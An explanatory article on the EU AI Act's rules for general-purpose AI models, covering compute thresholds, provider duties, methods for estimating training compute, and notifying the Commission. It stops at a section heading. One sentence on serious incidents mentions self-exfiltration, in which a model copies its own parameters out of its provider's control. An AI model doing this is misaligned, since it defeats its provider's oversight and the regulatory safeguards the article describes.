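# General-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act: the training-compute threshold, notification to the AI Office and the code of practice

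## What the law requires, and of whom

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning working software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act sorts these systems by risk. It bans some practices, such as emotion recognition at work outside medical and safety uses, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, for example in law enforcement or border control. It sets lighter disclosure requirements for chatbots and deepfakes. All other systems are free of requirements. They made up 85% of AI systems according to estimates from the time of the proposal, cited in a list of questions and answers from the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

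A separate part of the Act, Chapter V, governs general-purpose AI models, the large trained models behind products such as ChatGPT. Lawmakers added it late. *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a chapter by Lee and Chaudhry for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the draft.

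### Why models have their own rules

A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system that someone can use. Three different companies can build the same model into a customer-service tool, a coding assistant and a medical product. Each company has duties under the Act for its own system, and it can hardly meet them without knowing what the model can and cannot do. The model's developer holds most of that knowledge. The Commission gives the companies' dependence on the developer as the reason for placing a particular responsibility on model developers. A further reason is that some dangers come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and are therefore present in every product that uses them.

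Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for general-purpose AI models to be defined separately from AI systems for legal certainty; the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* reproduces the text. The distinction is less clear than the recital implies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a study of how governance texts use the two terms, found that definitions of "AI model" are sparse and often derivative. Some texts define a subtype, such as the general-purpose model, without defining "AI model" itself, which causes problems when a law gives model providers and system providers different duties.

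Supervision also depends on this split. National authorities oversee most AI systems. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office.

### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications, regardless of how it reaches the market. The definition includes self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical feature, but does not require it. In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

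Companies cannot use this definition as a test because it does not specify how wide a "wide range of tasks" must be. The European Commission concluded that it could not list the tasks or capabilities that make a model general. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead use the amount of computation that went into training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is an elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP here refers to the total number of operations, not a computer's speed. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data.

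Under the guidelines, two signs together indicate a general-purpose model:

- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros;
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The compute figure corresponds to the amount developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. It is based on recital 98, which gives a billion parameters as a mark of generality. The Commission proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several smaller models among its reference examples, which academic groups and nonprofits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the law is meant to cover. The second sign is based on language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers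 that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

Both signs are only indicative, and the guidelines give examples where they mislead. A model trained specifically to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, meets the criterion because it uses ten times the compute figure and produces text. But if transcription is all it can do competently, it is not a general-purpose model and Chapter V does not apply. The Commission reaches the same result for models that turn text into speech, sharpen images or generate music from lyrics. A chess program or weather model trained with the same compute does not meet the criterion in the first place, because it produces the wrong kind of output. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is in scope if it does show broad competence.

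An ordinary chatbot or coding model of commercial size is therefore easy to classify as general-purpose under the criterion. Specialised models with large training budgets are harder to classify, and their providers have to argue from what the model can do. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and has left open whether to add benchmarks later.

### Models with systemic risk

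Within this group, the Act singles out models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission designates it because it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. Systemic risk means a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk has to have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it has to be able to spread at scale along the chain of products built on the model.

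Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, Article 51(2) again uses compute. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The cumulative total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data as well as the main training run.

The 10^25 figure is in the Act and binds everyone, although a provider can try to rebut the presumption for a particular model. The 10^23 figure appears only in the guidelines, which do not bind providers; only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Much of what follows on providers, internal use and the boundaries of a model also rests only on the guidelines. A provider may read the Act differently, but it would then have to defend its reading against a regulator that has said it will base enforcement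 on the guidelines, and perhaps later in court.

The Commission can change both figures. It may revise the guidelines whenever experience or changes in technology justify it, and it may change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the AI Act empowers it to adopt. The Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes that threshold as "currently under review".

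### What providers owe

Article 53 sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models, whatever their level of risk, subject to an exception for open-source releases.

The first duty is to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. It covers details including the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The second is to provide separate documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. This explains the model's intended tasks, its capabilities and limits, and what integration requires. The European Commission expects providers to supply it without waiting for a request.

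The other two duties concern training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations of rights, the statements by which copyright holders opt out of text and data mining under a 2019 directive. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office.

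Providers of models with systemic risk have all of these duties and several more. They must notify the Commission of the model. Article 55 requires them to evaluate it with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The European Commission reads "serious incident" to include major security breaches, such as a cyberattack or the theft of the model's parameters, and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control. The Commission has since published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

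The table shows which duties apply to which models.

| Duty | Models without systemic risk | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream providers (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
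| Authorised representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere (Article 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission (Article 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the parameters along with information on architecture and use. Licences that limit use to research or require extra permission above a certain number of users do not qualify. The provider also may not charge for the model, and the Commission counts some indirect income as a charge, such as advertising revenue from a website that is the only place to use the model. A qualifying provider must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, because published parameters reveal little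 about the training data. The exemption ends once a model falls into the systemic-risk class.

The Act lets providers prove that they meet these duties by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate or by showing alternative adequate means of compliance.

### Who is a provider

These duties fall on the provider. Article 3(3) defines the provider as the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and sells it under its own brand, the provider is the company rather than the contractor. A developer that uploads a model to a public repository remains its provider, and the host does not become one. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the European Commission wants to look at each case.

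Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Almost any form of supply counts, including a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website, a phone app, or an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. An American or Chinese company that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as a French one, and must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU beforehand unless the open-source exemption applies.

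Under the guidelines, a model that never leaves the company that trained it still counts as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it internally to screen loan applications would probably fall under this rule. Internal use that meets neither condition does not count. But the European Commission's earlier set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), adds that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. That limit comes from recital 97, and recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not create duties by themselves, so a court might interpret the limit more narrowly than the Commission does.

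Sometimes a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and launches that product in Europe. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from that launch, with the original developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in products meant for the EU. If it has done so, the company that brought the product to Europe becomes the model's provider and must document a training process it never saw, which is a strong practical reason to leave such models out of European products. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, finds it convincing that the law should cover models that arrive inside someone else's product, but notes that this interpretation has yet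 to be confirmed in practice.

The Commission treats a company that modifies another provider's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and it accepts that few modifications currently do. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need cover only the modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the duties of Article 55.

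### One pre-training run, one model

Every duty applies to "a model", but developers usually keep changing a model after they first train it. They fine-tune it for conversation, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, merge its parameters with another model's and release updates for months. If the law treated each version as a new model, a provider would have to repeat the paperwork with every update.

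The European Commission avoids this by reading the word "model" broadly. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build its general capabilities. Everything that the provider, or someone acting for it, later develops from that run is part of the same model, both before and after release. A chat version, a coding version and an improved version a year later are all one model if they come from the same run. Product names don't affect this, so a successor from a new pre-training run is a new model even if it keeps the old brand.

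The provider therefore needs only one set of documentation per model but must keep it current, and must continue assessing systemic risk for as long as the model is in use. Compute also accumulates over this period, so a model that was below 10^25 FLOP at release can cross the threshold through later training. Under the guidelines, providers should keep counting. However, the Commission lists distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where a model begins and ends.

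### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

Three dates govern these rules, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out:

- From 2 August 2025 the duties apply to providers of models that reach the EU market after that date.
- From 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce them, including with fines.
- By 2 August 2027 providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

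The duties bound providers in law throughout the first year, although there were no sanctions, and the Commission could already decide which models carried systemic risk. For older models, the extra time covers the whole life of the model. Together with the rule on pre-training runs, this means that an update released in 2026 still benefits from the 2027 deadline if the underlying model was on the market before August 2025. Providers of these older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps.

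The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It is best known for delaying the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and it left Articles 51 to 55, the provision on fines for model providers and the three dates above unchanged. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no change to the basic duties.

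A few of the amendments do affect models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The July 2025 guidelines still describe that power and are out of date on this point. A new Article 4a allows, but does not require, model providers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, under strict safeguards and where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias.

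The largest change for the big developers is that, under the amended Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. A developer that sells a chatbot running on its own model, for example, now answers to the AI Office for the chatbot as well as the model. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

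## Estimating a model's training compute

Whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP depends partly on which calculations its provider includes, and the AI Act gives little detail on this. Article 51(2) refers only to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. Recital 111 adds that this includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", with pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission supplied the detail in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. Providers estimate the compute themselves. The Commission expects a first estimate before the large pre-training run starts, because providers have to plan and reserve computing resources for the run by then.

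By May 2026, the European Commission had not published a revised annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the guidelines' page still had only the text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, but these dates are probably errors because the note describes the same 10^23 criterion. The AI Office published new questions and answers in 2026 that cover compute thresholds and modified models, as CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports. They mostly restate the annex.

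### A narrow count and a cumulative count

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, the small adjustments by which a model learns. A small developer whose model is near 10^23 FLOP can therefore leave out the compute used to generate training data. To check whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a provider needs the cumulative amount, which also includes preparatory work such as generating training data.

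The European Commission's 2026 questions and answers make the difference less clear by describing both thresholds in terms of cumulative compute. The annex is more specific, so a small developer that follows it has the better argument.

### What counts

As a general rule, the cumulative amount includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples of what to count because it considered a complete list unworkable, given how much training methods vary and how quickly they change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had similarly recommended including computation by default and allowing exclusions only on clear criteria.

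| Computation | In the cumulative amount? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | It directly updates the model's parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider needed every sample in order to select the ones it kept |
| Training weights that the provider merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
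| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may look the same as other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through lessons that people learn |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
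| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None given |

Synthetic data is training material that a model or other software produced. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it abandons the experiment and uses none of the samples, it counts nothing. The questions and answers of 2026 add that the compute for generating private data counts on top of the compute for training on it. If the generating model is the same size as the new one, a private synthetic token (a word or a fragment of one) therefore adds about a third more to the total than a token taken from the web.

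If a provider merges two separately trained models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, even though merging takes almost no computation. If both models were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, it makes sense to count the shared pre-training run only once, but this is an interpretation, because the annex does not mention that case.

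The rule on counting research compute changed during drafting. The European Commission's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), let providers leave out all compute used before the large pre-training run, including prototypes, small test runs and the tuning of training settings. Under the final version, providers can leave out research done at any stage if it helped the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". If they reuse weights from a test run, the compute used to train those weights counts. The wording is less clear about automated searches, in which software tries many settings and picks the best one with no person involved, but on a strict reading their compute also counts.

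The last three exclusions in the table come without stated reasons, but two have likely explanations. A reward model scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The provider normally doesn't include the reward model when it releases the finished model. Training software often deletes activations, the intermediate results of a calculation, to free memory and recalculates them later. The second calculation yields the same numbers, so it cannot make the model more capable. The exclusion of parent models in distillation is harder to justify, because a student model gains from what its parent learned.

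### Estimating from the hardware

Providers may use any method that is accurate enough. The European Commission describes two, and the hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips, usually GPUs (graphics processing units).
- L is the time for which they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
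- U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak which the chips actually reach.

Suppose a provider trains a model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds. The annex uses a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second for this chip, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

C = 16,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The run passes the systemic-risk threshold on its nineteenth day and finishes at more than three times the threshold. Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to know before training. The same run would total 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 50%.

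If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the provider mixes chip types, it uses a weighted average for H. The utilisation figure should leave out recomputed activations. Some monitoring tools include them, which makes the result about a third too high in the extreme case where the software repeats the entire forward calculation.

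Large training runs sometimes go wrong, and the engineers return to an earlier saved copy of the model. The updates made since that copy never reach the finished model, so the general rule suggests subtracting the hours spent on them, although the annex has no express provision for this.

### Estimating from the architecture

The other approach counts the operations themselves. In a forward pass, a model processes a piece of training data and makes a prediction. In the backward pass that follows, the training software calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. Training compute is the number of forward passes multiplied by the number of operations in one forward and one backward pass combined.

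For some large language models with a dense transformer architecture, the European Commission accepts a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

- P is the total number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.

A transformer is the usual kind of neural network for language, and "dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. One of the Commission's reference models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission enters as 10 trillion.

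The formula 6 × P × D leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to each other, which grows with the length of the text. A footnote in the annex therefore limits the formula to models whose parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Hardly any model fails that test, since general-purpose models have billions of parameters and a twelfth of a million-token input is only about 83,000. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the annex cites for the formula, instead compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, which is in the thousands. By that measure, training on very long documents can take noticeably more compute than the formula gives, and a provider that does much of it is better off using the hardware method.

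#### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for any one token. The estimate for such a model depends heavily on whether P counts all the parameters or only those active for each token. For example, if a model has 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP using all the parameters but 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, using only the active ones.

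The active parameters are the sensible choice because the chips do no calculations with the experts that a token skips. The figure of 5.4 × 10^25 would include operations that never took place. This is an interpretation of the guidelines, since the final annex defines P as the total number of parameters and offers the formula only for dense models. It is well supported, though, because the Commission's general method requires the number of operations in a full pass, which for this kind of model depends on the active parameters. Its draft of April 2025 also defined P as the parameters "active per forward pass". A provider that builds the experts from an existing model's weights must add the compute that went into that model.

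#### Using both methods

The draft checked one method against the other using a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The architecture formula gives 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP. The model's documentation implied 35,000 hours of GPU time on chips with a peak of 300 teraFLOP per second and 56% utilisation, which gives 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The two results differ by about 7%.

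Erben and colleagues recommended that the regulator require both figures from every provider, since a large gap between them may point to a mistake or a false report. They also warned that no standard method exists for measuring compute across different architectures and training methods. The Commission asks for only one estimate, but a second is still useful because nobody outside the company can easily check the first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of compute rules in several jurisdictions, found that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

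### Precision and the 30% margin

Chips can calculate with numbers of different precision. A number stored in 8 bits is less exact than one stored in 16, but a chip can process it faster. The European Commission counts all operations equally toward training compute, regardless of precision.

The peak speed used in the hardware formula still depends on numerical precision. The 989 teraFLOP per second in the first example is the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, and its peak for 8-bit numbers is about twice as high. A provider that trains in 8-bit format should use the higher peak and measure utilisation against it. The final annex does not state this explicitly, but the draft mentioned number formats as a reason for averaging H.

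An estimate is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The draft was stricter in one respect, as it presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission says it allows the wider margin because precise estimates are difficult to make, for example before training is complete. In return, providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. For the H100 run above, the margin extends from 2.3 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so it does not affect the classification.

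### A model that crosses the threshold after pre-training

Whether a model near the threshold exceeds it can depend on the smaller items in the count. Suppose a provider trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. To obtain the synthetic text, the provider generated 3 trillion private tokens with an older model of the same size. After pre-training, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the new model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on 1 trillion of them. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token, compared with 6 × P for training.

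| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × P × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × P × 3 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 2 × P × 2 trillion | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: training on attempts | 6 × P × 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 10.6 × 10^24 = 1.06 × 10^25 |

The model's pre-training compute was 10% below the threshold, but the compute used to generate text takes the total above it. If only parameter updates counted, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold.

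Later stages of training can add more compute than this. In its draft of April 2025, the European Commission still assumed that pre-training accounted for the vast majority of the compute used to train the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went into post-training. At that share, a model would reach 10^25 FLOP in total with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training.

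#### Attempts in reinforcement learning

Training on the attempts clearly counts because it updates the parameters. Whether generating the attempts, called rollouts, also counts is a matter of interpretation, because the annex does not mention it. But rollouts are data that a model generates privately and then learns from, and they help make the model more capable. Both the general rule and the rule on synthetic data therefore point towards counting them, including those the provider discards.

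It is less clear whether the compute for scoring them counts. The Commission excludes the compute for training a reward model, but has no exclusion for running one. If a reward model with 100 billion parameters reads all 2 trillion tokens, that takes another 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP and raises the total to 1.10 × 10^25. The general rule suggests including this compute, since the scores determine what the model learns. A provider would have a weak case for leaving it out as a kind of evaluation, because the annex excludes only "purely diagnostic" processes.

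#### An estimate close to the threshold

With a 30% margin, the estimate of 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP means the true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 × 10^25 to 1.38 × 10^25, which is on either side of the 10^25 threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, and the annex has no rule for these cases.

The guidelines require notification within two weeks if the "estimated value" meets the threshold. This most naturally means the central estimate, so the provider in the example should notify and cannot subtract 30% first. An estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 does not meet the threshold, so the provider has to keep monitoring its compute. However, the European Commission also wants to hear from providers once they can reasonably foresee that a model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, and a model with an estimate that close may well be.

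The margin also does not change the Act's presumption, which depends on how much compute the training actually used. If the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the model is over the threshold even if its provider carefully estimated 9.0 × 10^24 and documented the method well, though the documentation would help to show good faith. A provider this close to the threshold can reduce the uncertainty by using logs of the actual run instead of planning assumptions.

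### Modifying someone else's model

A company that modifies another provider's model also has to estimate compute, because it becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's draft would have set fixed limits of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk, whereas the final limit depends on the original model's compute. Under a fixed limit, a company could make much smaller changes to a large model than to a small one before becoming a provider, because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute.

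Suppose a company trains the model from the previous example on another 500 billion tokens of legal and medical text. That takes 6 × 100 billion × 500 billion = 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of the original 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.5 × 10^24, so this modification uses less than a tenth of the compute required. The company would need to train on almost 6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

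Often the modifier does not know the original figure. If the original provider has not disclosed it and the modifier cannot estimate it, the European Commission replaces it with a fallback:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original is a model with systemic risk;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it is any other general-purpose model.

For models above 10^25 FLOP, the fallback is never higher than the real limit, and for those just above the threshold the two are nearly the same. For other models they can differ widely. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that trains it on a further 200 billion tokens uses 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the original compute. This is far below the real limit of 6 × 10^23 FLOP but above the fallback, so the company becomes a provider only if it neither knows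 nor can estimate the original compute. A modifier therefore has good reason to look for the parameter and token counts in the model's documentation, because those are the only inputs the architecture formula requires.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's thresholds for modifications as relatively high. That is true of the one-third rule but much less so of the lower fallback. The European Commission's own summary of the guidelines mentions only the one-third rule, and a reader who stops there could miss the fallback.

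The one-third rule also allows a modified model to cross the systemic-risk threshold without anyone having to notify. Suppose a model was trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company uses 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it. The original compute counts towards the modified model's total, which is therefore 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the modification used only 22% of the original compute, less than one-third, so the company is not a provider and does not have to notify. The original provider's own model remains under the threshold. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The draft had a separate rule for such cases, which made the modifier responsible if the original compute and the modification compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission left it out of the final text. The one-third criterion is only indicative, however, so the Commission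 could still argue that a particular modification changed the model's capabilities or risk enough to make the company a provider.

When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's API without holding the weights, it is unclear whether the company or the developer is modifying the model. The Commission decides this case by case and considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. If the developer is considered the modifier, the fine-tuning compute presumably counts toward the developer's cumulative total.

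### Distillation from private outputs

A developer that trains a student model on a parent model's outputs need not count the compute used to train the parent, but must count the compute used to produce the outputs unless those outputs are publicly accessible. This follows from the annex, and the European Commission confirmed it in its 2026 questions and answers.

Suppose a dense parent model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It generates 2 trillion tokens to train a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 0.24 × 10^24. The student's total is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, even though the parent is far above it. If the developer had instead made the small model by cutting down the parent and keeping some of its weights, the parent's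 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP would count in full under the rule on inherited weights.

So the rules favour one way of making a small model over another, even when the resulting models are equally capable. Erben and colleagues warned more generally that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to choose methods that comply with its wording but not its purpose.

In some forms of distillation, the parent processes existing documents and outputs its probabilities for each next token, and the student learns from these probabilities rather than from generated text. It is open to interpretation whether the probabilities are "synthetic data". The parent's forward passes contribute to the student's capabilities either way, so their compute probably counts under the general rule.

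A developer may also use outputs from another company's model without knowing how large that model is or how many outputs were filtered out. The European Commission's draft allowed reasonable estimates in this case, provided the developer documented its method, but the final annex has no such passage. Its documentation requirements suggest that an estimate is still acceptable, but the 30% margin applies to the total, so a poor guess about a large parent model could put the total outside that margin. The exemption for publicly accessible data does not cover a private collection of outputs from a commercial chatbot, although a developer might argue that they are public because anyone can use the chatbot.

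Under the guidelines, one pre-training run makes one model. If the same company makes both the parent and the student, it is also unclear whether that one model includes a student with newly initialised weights. If it does, the student shares the parent's classification, and the student's own compute total no longer matters.

### Training after release

Recital 111 refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", but the European Commission's count continues after release. Suppose the provider in the second example had released its model before the reinforcement learning, at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and had added the remaining 1.0 × 10^24 in an update three months later. The update would take the model over the threshold under the guidelines, but not if the count stopped at the first release.

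The Commission has the stronger case for counting training after a model's first release. Article 51(2), the binding provision, has no time limit, and the recital describes what the total "includes", which leaves room for more. One can also read "deployment" as the deployment of each version, in which case the reinforcement learning took place before the updated version was deployed. A cut-off at first release would let a company avoid the threshold by publishing an unfinished model. A provider could still argue for that cut-off from the plain words of the recital, which would have little purpose if later training also counted. No court has settled the point in the sources available so far, and counting training over a model's whole life remains the Commission's interpretation.

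Running the finished model for users, known as inference, does not add to its training compute, even though a model can solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how compute rules apply to AI models in use, found that the AI Act's threshold does not address inference. The Commission's draft explicitly excluded techniques that improve a model only during inference, such as scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan or use tools. The final annex lacks this exclusion, but the Act refers to computation used for "training", which leads to the same result.

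The boundary is harder to draw when a provider later trains on its users' conversations. The model's answers are private, model-generated data, so the literal rule on synthetic data would include the compute used to produce them. But the provider originally used that compute to serve customers. Recital 111 refers to activities "intended" to enhance capabilities, which supports excluding that compute, while the annex's rule covers all compute that contributed to capabilities, whatever its purpose. A provider near the threshold would have to choose one reading and record the choice among its assumptions.

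## Notifying the Commission

When a provider estimates that a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, Article 52(1) requires it to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A provider that already has its estimate would find it hard to justify a filing on the fourteenth day as "without delay". The European Commission's *Article 52*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, includes no waiting period or approval step, so the provider can start or continue training while the Commission deals with the notification.

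### What triggers the duty

Article 52(1) refers to high-impact capabilities in general, of which compute is only the presumed sign. Read literally, it also covers a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the most advanced models. The European Commission reads the duty more narrowly in its guidelines. As long as no delegated act adds other benchmarks, it recognises only two triggers:

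- the model meets or will meet the 10^25 FLOP threshold;
- another company modifies a model with high-impact capabilities heavily enough to become the provider of the result.

The first trigger covers nearly every case. A provider of a small but very capable model can cite the guidelines as grounds for not notifying, but the guidelines don't bind a court. The short summary above the official text of Article 52, which has no legal force, gives "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities" as alternatives.

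### Why the deadline usually falls before training

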